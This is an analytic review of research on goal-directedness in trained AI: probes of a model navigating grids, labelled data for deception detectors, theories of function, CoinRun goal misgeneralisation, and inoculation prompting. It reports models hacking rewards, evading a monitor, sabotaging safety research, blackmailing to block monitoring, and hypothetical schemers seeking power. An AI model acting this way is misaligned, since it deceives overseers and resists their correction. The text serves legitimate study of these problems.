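Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine tests of behaviour with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text versions of grids with walls, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

Arghal and colleagues first changed the grids in ways that left the task equally hard, such as rotating or reflecting them, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on tricks that suited particular layouts. Adding a key with no door to open had more effect. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had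 a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. These figures fit either a weaker second goal or a bad habit.

They then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. The model seems to contain a rough map of the grid, though not one that a linear probe can read. Because the more accurate probe was non-linear, it may have computed some of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations. The same problem arises with mappings so powerful that they can match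 a network to almost any algorithm.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. They infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Comparing the model's moves with its decoded map is useful because it separates beliefs from aims, which behaviour alone can't do. But some of the agreement would have arisen by chance. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being right on any map that misplaces the agent or the goal by a square or two. The decoded map explained 88.4% of mistakes on fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes. Comparing the model's moves with maps decoded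 from unrelated runs could show how much of the agreement is coincidence.

Another reason for doubt is that the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map. About 87% of them were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. If the map showed what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, its moves should fit the map at least as well as the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the map may fit worse because they reduced a blurred map to a single best guess for each position. Allowing several candidate positions did improve the fit, but it would do so whatever the model was doing, because a move then counts as right if it suits any one of them.

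Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations at the end of it. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat, because anyone who knew roughly where the goal was could do much better by guessing several moves in that direction.

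Interventions gave less support than the probes did. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had detected the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model stated its move. The probes may therefore have detected information that the model wasn't using at those points.

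Even a perfect map would mainly show what the model believed. The grid in the prompt marks the goal square, so a model told to avoid that square, or to count the walls, would probably represent the square's position too. Comparing these instructions on the same grids would come closer to testing whether anything in the model represents the square as the place to reach.

### Deception detectors need labelled examples

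These problems make it harder to build deception detectors, tools that would warn developers when an AI system is trying to mislead them. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

Behaviour can mislead without any such aim. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about how her opponent will react. To find out whether the dog also acts on a belief about how its owner will react, we would have to see what it does in other circumstances, such as when its owner is obviously sceptical.

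Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to write more critical summaries of applicants of other nationalities, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing critically about some people. Only the first would be strategic deception, and we can't tell which happened until we know more about how the model produces its summaries.

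Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story. In one test, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are still secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues showed it prompts from this set of tests and asked who had most likely written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model took the exchange for fiction, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

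A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it stuck to this claim so firmly that they think it may have believed it. So an example that looks like a lie about the model's identity might be an honest mistake.

If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We can usually guess what an animal wants, since most animals seek food, safety and mates. Language models are harder because we have to infer both their beliefs and their wants from what they do, and most of what a chatbot does is talk. We can often catch a chatbot contradicting itself, but it may be unclear which of the two statements it believes.

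Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. If a model writes out a plan to deceive someone in its reasoning, the label is usually clear, but a detector tested on such cases might only recognise written plans and miss a model that didn't write its plan down. Researchers can train a model to believe something false and then hide that belief, but they still have to check that the training produced a belief. Agents that take actions may provide better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say, but those actions also have more possible explanations.

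A detector trained on simple cases might still work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. But nobody could show that it worked without examples of strategic deception that people trust. Developers would want that evidence before pausing a model's release because of a detector's alarm, especially if the model's behaviour gave them no other reason to worry.

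## Does training give a network a purpose of its own?

Developers often can't tell from a model's behaviour what it is trying to do, but they usually know how they trained it. On one view, that training determines what the model is for. This view comes from the selected-effects theory in the philosophy of biology, according to which a part's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave more descendants, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

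Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this lets us explain a trait by its effects without supposing that anyone planned it. For example, people have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood.

A heart's selected function is not intrinsic because it depends on the heart's history, and a perfect duplicate that came about by chance would lack that function. But the function doesn't depend on an interpreter either, because hearts kept animals alive long before anyone studied them. Searle holds that the heart's function is relative to our values. A defender of selected functions can reply that the pumping of earlier hearts would explain why hearts exist even if nobody valued survival. This explanation provides a non-arbitrary standard for a heart's performance, though not a reason to care whether the heart meets it.

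The theory needs limits. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people isn't the leak's function, even though it explains why the leak persists. Nicholas Shea therefore limits functions to those created by natural selection, learning from feedback, or contributing to an organism's own survival. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

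### Content and error

Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Shea have all used histories of selection or learning to explain how an internal state can represent something and be wrong about it. Correlation isn't enough to explain error. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolution selected for detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Such errors can be common. Prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

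Dretske's theory relies on learning. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state. That state came to control the pecking partly because it correlated with red pellets, so Dretske says the state now represents them.

If a similar account is true of neural networks, their training could help determine what their activations represent. We would then have a reason to reject some of the mappings that match a network to almost any algorithm, but which algorithm the network runs would depend partly on its past.

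### Is changing one network's weights selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it is close enough. They hold that a configuration of weights has a function, determined by its role in reducing the loss during training. Butlin compares the two processes in more detail:

| | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | One network |
| What persists or disappears | Traits | Combinations of weights |
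| Input | The conditions facing a new generation | A training example |
| Output | The effects of the organisms' traits | The network's answer or action |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Loss or reward |

One difference is that a single network is not a population and doesn't reproduce. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls natural selection an "intrinsically population level" process. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single object can undergo a more general kind of selection. The paper's example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. If we spin every wheel at random once a second, we should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. If we stop each wheel once it shows the right letter, we need at most about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or ten minutes. The right letters accumulate because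 they are right, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

Arthur sets three conditions for this kind of selection. A system's features must vary, some states must last longer than others, and each state must be about as lasting as the ones just before it. A series of finer and finer sieves doesn't qualify because it sorts gravel without producing any new variation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, does qualify in his view. It repeatedly changes the weights s by the rule

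s → s − η∇L,

where L is the loss, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. The steps vary because each one uses a random sample of the training data. They get smaller near a minimum of the loss, so good weights last longer than bad ones.

But lasting isn't enough to give a weight a function. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the rule never changes it, so a useless weight can last as long as a useful one. Developers also often reduce η toward the end of training, which makes all the weights last longer. To have a function, a weight must have its value *because of* its effect on the loss, which is closer to how Goldstein and Levinstein put it.

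Another difference is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't matter, because both processes make clear what counts as normal and abnormal performance. Arthur compares gradient descent to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder chooses among existing animals, while gradient descent changes a single network step by step without producing alternatives to reject.

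A mathematical result makes this difference look less important. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses training by random mutation, in which the loss determines which mutations survive. It proves that, for very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and that the noise averages out over many runs. So a process that does produce and reject variants changes the weights, on average, as gradient descent does. It would be odd if only one of the two could give a network functions.

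It is also unclear what training selects. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as a supply of variants and says gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns among them. But the loss usually measures only the network's outputs, so a component can get a function only by contributing to those outputs, much as a kidney gets its function by helping to keep a whole animal alive. We can learn what a component does now by experimenting on the finished network, but to learn which of its effects explains why it is there, we would also have to know what happened during training.

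### Functions without goals

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue goals. Butlin thinks many trained networks are like this. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier whose training compared each answer with the correct label. It has the function of classifying images, but its answers never affected which image came next, so it couldn't learn to choose an answer for its effect on later ones.

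He contrasts it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. DQN estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each action it receives a reward R, reaches a new state s′, and corrects its estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the action that seems best in the new state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose one move earns nothing but makes possible a second move that earns 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, so the first correction raises the value of the second move toward 10. Once it is there, and if γ is 0.9, the correction for the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. DQN therefore learns to make the first move because of what it leads to.

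Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only if the way it learned to produce its outputs was sensitive to their consequences. An agent remains one after its weights stop changing, because its history still explains what it does. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, however, most trained policies with fixed weights are not agents.

On Butlin's account, a language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. This holds even if people later use the model to write long passages one word at a time. Further training may well meet his condition if the model writes whole responses and receives a reward for each one, because its early words then affect what it can write later.

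The CoinRun agent should also count, since it learned from rewards that came at the end of a series of moves. It learned to reach the coin because doing so brought reward, which suggests that reaching the coin was its goal in Butlin's sense even while it was running past. If so, running past the coin was a failure, but knowing the goal doesn't help us predict that the agent will do it. Butlin says his account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit.

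### Predicting text, telling the truth and pleasing raters

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) gives an example of how training could determine what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that outputs "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to name the capital correctly.

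Williams argues that the first training stage, pre-training, gives a model the task of prediction, because it rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Many models then go through preference tuning, in which people rate answers and a second network learns to predict the ratings. That network's scores serve as the reward. The raters may reject an answer because it is false, so Williams thinks a tuned model can have the task of giving true answers.

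Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, but that preference tuning can add the ultimate function of making true statements. They also think that a prompt can create a temporary function. For instance, a model might learn from a few examples in its prompt to match colour names to numerical colour codes. Its weights don't change, but a standard outside the text now determines whether it gets the next colour right.

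The distinction affects how researchers should interpret experiments. Williams discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues on two models that had only been pre-trained. When the researchers pushed the activations for a city's name away from the city's true coordinates, the models became worse at identifying the city's country. Williams argues that if the models' task was prediction, the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable rather than less accurate. They should also have tested whether the models relied on a map of the world or on a record of which words occur together.

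*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a general difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories of this kind. A frog snaps at flies, which are small, dark, flying things. If all the small, dark, flying things around it were flies, it is unclear how its history could settle whether it represents flies or small, dark, flying things. Shea answers that the frog's ancestors benefited because the things they caught were flies, or nutritious, and not because they were small and dark. Yet Neander holds that a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving things, because states that responded to such things helped its ancestors hunt. The two may be describing different parts of the process, with Shea explaining what the snapping is for and Neander what the visual state detects.

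The same distinction removes some of the uncertainty about language models, because predicting text and tracking the world can be compatible functions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. The model as a whole could then have the function of predicting text while some of its parts have the function of tracking the world, just as the heart pumps blood to help supply the body with oxygen.

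Telling the truth is harder to reconcile with pleasing raters. Williams denies that pre-training selects for truth, because it doesn't penalise text that is false but likely. By the same reasoning, preference tuning doesn't select for truth where raters are mistaken, because it rewards false answers they believe and penalises true ones they don't. One could reply that raters often approve of an answer because it is true, so truth still helps explain how the model turned out. That is plausible for questions raters can check, but not for questions they usually get wrong. The case that training selected for being right is stronger if a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, because a convincing mistake then gets no reward.

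Two people could agree about what happened in training, including which answers earned a reward, and still disagree about whether to call the network's function "telling the truth" or "pleasing raters".

### When the feedback changes

Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that trains a network to predict which borrowers will default. The bank then decides that some mistakes cost more than others, so it trains the network further, now scoring each mistake by how much money it loses. Afterwards the network makes more mistakes about who will default, but the bank's profits rise. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the network has changed from a default detector into a *costly*-default detector. Its "yes" used to mean that a loan was safe from default and now means that it is safe from costly default, so by the new standard the network isn't making more mistakes.

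Language models go through a similar change. On a question that most people get wrong, pre-training favours the common wrong answer, while preference tuning may favour the correct one. If the model still gives the wrong answer after tuning, is it performing its old function or failing at its new one?

After tuning, a model as a whole might have the function of answering well, while a component that tuning did not change might still have the function of predicting text. Traits can also gain new functions as they evolve. Feathers, for example, probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. It is unclear how much tuning it takes to replace an old function. One small update seems too little, and there may be no exact point at which the function changes.

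### The same weights with different histories

If functions depend on history, two identical networks can have different functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance. On this view, Swampman's heart isn't for pumping and his thoughts aren't about anything, because he has no history of selection or learning. Cappelen and Dever call this "an arguably bad result". Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. The random numbers that happen to match the CoinRun agent's weights would have no goals in Butlin's sense either.

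A less far-fetched case is a network that learns to imitate an agent. Suppose we record what DQN does in each state of a game and train a second network to copy it, the way AlexNet learned its labels. The two play alike, but Butlin says only DQN is an agent. DQN learned directly from the consequences of its moves, while those consequences affected the imitator's learning only through the examples it copied.

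Ordinary copies make this awkward. Developers run the same model on many computers by copying its weights. It is natural to say that each copy keeps the original's functions, since it has those weights only because training produced them. But the imitator also plays as it does only because DQN earned rewards for playing that way. Copying weights is no more sensitive to the consequences of a move than imitation is, so Butlin would need some other reason to say that a goal survives weight copying but not imitation.

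Editing weights by hand raises a related problem. Suppose Poland moved its capital and a researcher changed a few of a model's weights so that it gave the new one. The change would have an obvious use but no selected function, because training didn't select it. *Rethinking Biological Functions* makes the same objection about a newly invented gadget and about a new trait that helps bacteria survive before natural selection has had time to act on it. The paper proposes instead that a part's function is its contribution to a goal. We would then need to know a trained network's goals before we could identify the functions of its parts.

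If the researcher resumed training and the new weights were kept because they reduced the loss, the weights would acquire a selected function without changing. This sounds strange if we expect a function to cause the network's behavior, but less so if a function is part of the explanation of how the network came to be that way. Two networks with the same weights will respond in the same way to any input, including an attempt to switch them off, whatever their functions are. Their training history is useful for prediction mainly because nobody can work out everything the weights will do.

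### What part do the designers play?

People choose the training data and the loss, so a network's function may seem to come from their intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the choices people make in designing an AI system are a kind of selection, as with other artefacts. If designers' intentions determined a network's function, that function would be observer-relative, like a screwdriver's.

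But training can select for something the developers didn't intend. Developers who want true answers may reward convincing ones by mistake, and training then selects for convincing answers. In a later stage of the bank example, the programmers use the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise, but the programmers no longer know which patterns in a loan application the network responds to. They had no particular pattern in mind when they chose the feedback, so their intentions can't be what makes the network sensitive to one.

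A function can also result partly from people's choices without depending on how anyone interprets it. If everyone forgot how a network had been trained, it would still be true that its weights have their current values because those values reduced the loss.

We can tell from a network's training history whether it was trained on a reward or on its opposite, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't do from behaviour alone. Training either raised the reward or lowered it, and which of these happened is a fact about how the weights changed, however engineers write the sign. From the history we can learn which outcome training selected for, but not whether the finished network contains a planner that seeks that outcome.

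Cappelen and Dever give the observer a larger role. They list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the aims of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose between these, but suggest preferring whichever would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. If that principle determined what the system was for, its purpose would depend partly on its interpreters. Someone who defends selected functions can reject the principle and treat the three as different relations, since what the designers intended can differ from what helps the system stay in use, and both can differ from what its training rewarded.

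## Do models come to pursue what they were rewarded for?

Even if a network's training history settles what the network is for, we may still want to know what it will try to do. The way a reward changes a network's weights does not imply that the network will come to want the reward or the outcome that earned it, though people often assume one or the other.

### What a reward does to the weights

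In the simplest policy-gradient method, the network acts, the training program works out a reward R, and the program then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave action a in situation s, and η is the step size. Changing the weights in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), makes that action more likely. The reward only scales this change. A large reward makes the action much more likely in similar situations, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

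Suppose an agent has a single weight, w, and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and left otherwise. If w is 0, it goes right half the time. When it does, the gradient is 1 − p, or 0.5. If η is 0.1 and the reward is 10, w rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent now goes right about 62% of the time. A reward of 20 would have raised that to about 73%.

The agent doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen. The training program uses the reward after the agent has acted, and the agent may never receive it as an input. The update also carries no information about why the action earned a reward. If the agent goes right and touches a coin, its weights change the same way whether the programmer meant to reward touching the coin or going right.

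Practical methods usually compare the reward with an expected reward, which in CoinRun comes from the critic. Some methods for language models instead compare the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. If every answer earns the same reward, the weights hardly change, however high that reward is.

### Do agents want reward?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used these mechanics to argue that trained agents do not generally optimise reward. Many people had expected a clever enough agent to pursue the reward signal itself, for example by taking control of whatever produces it.

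Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to bin the rubbish, and those were presumably about rubbish and bins. The robot might later learn what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear up, so a robot that cares about clearing up has a reason not to press it.

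Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward just because it selects for agents that get a lot of it, since it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the place the agent must reach is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love.

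Turner's argument was about agents that learn a policy directly, without planning. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Some of the disagreement is also about whether the target belongs to the training process or to the policy it produces. A training process can search for weights that earn more reward even if the policy never takes reward into account.

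A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. This is a further difficulty for Turner's earlier argument that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

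He also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a model might write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. It might do this because it wants reward, because it wants to pass the test, or just because it has a habit of taking shortcuts. Even if it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", it could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

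Turner counts an agent as reward-seeking if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude the chance to change its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong drive to tamper with its reward, but an agent could seek reward without tampering.

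### Coins, gems and keys

CoinRun is the best-known counterexample to the idea that an agent comes to want whatever earned it reward, even if it doesn't come to want reward itself. But the agent only ran past the coin some of the time. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment, they trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels.

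Coins often lie in the path of anything moving right, so an agent can get many of them without pursuing them. A simple program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

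"The agent wants to go right" could be a fact about the agent or only a summary of what it did when researchers moved the coin. The description also predicted the result of a different test, which is one reason to think it is more than a summary. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so the agent could walk through it. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this agent kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

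But this finding is about how the agent acts, and not everything in the trained system fits it. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, whether a coin was present made no clear difference to its estimates.

How we describe an agent's goal also depends on the test we choose. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line was in the way). Because this test set colour against shape, we might say that the agent wants yellow things. If the choice had been between a yellow line and a yellow gem, we would have learned something about shape instead.

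Langosco and colleagues add that choosing the gem is goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The designers' intentions therefore affect whether the agent made a mistake, but not whether it prefers the gem.

In both of these experiments, two descriptions fitted the training levels perfectly, but an agent can learn the wrong description even when it fits imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, but not for collecting keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that keys may have been easier to learn to pursue because the agent came across them more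 often than it earned rewards.

### Changing the levels but not the reward

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it in tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level. But a little variation in position isn't always enough. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

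The programmers didn't change the reward function in any of these experiments. When the coin was always at the end, an agent that ran right earned as much as one that looked for coins. Once some coins were elsewhere, an agent that ran right sometimes missed them, so training strengthened whatever led the agent to the coin. What an agent learns to pursue therefore depends on both the reward function and the situations in which the agent earns rewards.

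Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's behaviour without giving it any rewards on the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The images didn't show which was intended, so a person had to choose, and picked the coin. The agent then trained on that candidate and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two.

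### The same behaviour under different instructions

With language models, developers can also change the instructions that accompany the rewarded behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study, published in November 2025, in which Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and some also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When Anthropic told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, they still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

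Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with publicly available weights. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and hints about how to pass the tests without solving the problems, such as ending the program before any test could run. In some runs, the instructions included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". As a control, they also trained models on a version of the tasks in which these tricks didn't work.

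They then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Across five runs, models that had learned to cheat without the extra instruction became clearly more misaligned, while those whose instruction permitted cheating scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

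Models can therefore learn to cheat on the same tasks, for the same reward, and still behave very differently from one another elsewhere. The reward alone can't explain the difference, since only the instructions changed.

Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but what it said poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on these documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for theirs.

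Not every replication has found such clear effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open-weight models, which learned to cheat fairly reliably but showed inconsistent misalignment. When the models learned how to cheat only from hints in the prompt, even the most misaligned runs had average misalignment rates of only 4.0% to 6.4%. One run that added earlier training on invented documents about cheating reached 14.8%. Inoculation instructions, which asked for cheating, didn't reduce misalignment, but commenters on the post agreed that the rates in those experiments were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this.

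### Why would permission make a difference?

The update rule suggests one explanation. In the example with one weight, the gradient for going right was 1 − p. If an instruction had already made the agent 95% likely to go right, the same reward of 10 would have raised w by only 0.1 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.05, a tenth as much as before. Similarly, if an instruction already makes cheating likely, rewarding cheating should change the model less, including in ways that would affect its behaviour without the instruction.

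Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so the model could produce it without learning to use Spanish in general.

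They also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model broadly malicious. Telling the model during training that it was evil, or that its code often contained subtle errors, greatly reduced this effect. A very similar prompt that mentioned code but not errors didn't help, so the reduction depended on what the prompt said.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out any cheating before training, yet some still worked, so the proposed explanation can't fully explain the results.

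Part of the effect may come from removing a familiar prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant prompts could also suppress what a model had learned. For example, when they trained a model on bad medical advice, including a prompt that described the model as a chess player partly prevented wider misalignment. The model may have learned to misbehave mainly when that prompt was present. In several of their experiments, varying the wording of the inoculation prompts removed much of the protection.

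But a familiar prompt doesn't seem to explain everything. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that prompts describing the unwanted behaviour worked better than placebo prompts.

In either case, a model that behaves well without the training prompt may behave badly with it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so and to handle everything else truthfully. When they gave it that prompt with questions that weren't trivia, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's answers and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. In another experiment, models trained to write insecure code under a prompt calling them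 evil also gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

As with the coin, how we describe what the models learned depends on how we test them. Someone who tested these models without a special prompt might conclude that they had good aims, while someone who used a prompt like the one in training might conclude the opposite. Both would be right about the behaviour they saw. It would be better to describe when the models behave in each way, but nobody can try every prompt.

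### Several motives that fit the same training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), treat a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will survive, they ask what actions each would cause and whether those actions would help the pattern keep its influence.

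If reward is all that determines this, at least three kinds of motive do equally well:

- A reward-seeker wants reward, so it does whatever earns the most.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only later, such as long-term power. It earns reward in training so that developers will deploy it without changing its aims.
- A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, can also earn the most reward if the motives have the right strengths.

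All three would lead to the same actions in training but could lead to very different ones afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a reward-seeker to keep doing roughly what training would reward, and a schemer to try to gain power. A patchwork's behavior would depend on the motives in it.

The motive that developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. If disobeying an instruction can earn more reward, a model that always obeys will earn less than one that wants reward. Rewards that better matched what developers intended would reduce this disadvantage, but they wouldn't rule out the other motives, since a schemer would earn those rewards too.

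Developers could try to distinguish some of the candidate motives by credibly offering the model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows developers will respond by trying to change it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants to be deployed unchanged. But a model with good motives might also refuse, so a refusal would be evidence against reward-seeking but would not show that the model was safe.

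When several motives earn the same reward, other features of training may determine which one a model learns. A simple motive that works in every situation might be easier to learn than a long list of specialized ones. A schemer has to work out why earning reward now would help it later, so motives that lead to the same action faster might have an advantage. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which some people take as a reason to expect scheming. One commenter on the post objects that we can't conclude anything from counting goals unless we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one.

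Mallen and Shlegeris also warn against assuming that a trained model will earn as much reward as possible. Many current models seem to finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, and reward can't reinforce an action that a model never takes. If early punishment discourages a model from one kind of cheating, the model may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

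Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models might change their motives by reflecting on them, or pick up new ones from other models after deployment. He points out that much of what people want today comes from cultural evolution rather than natural selection, and expects culture to shape the motives of AI systems too.

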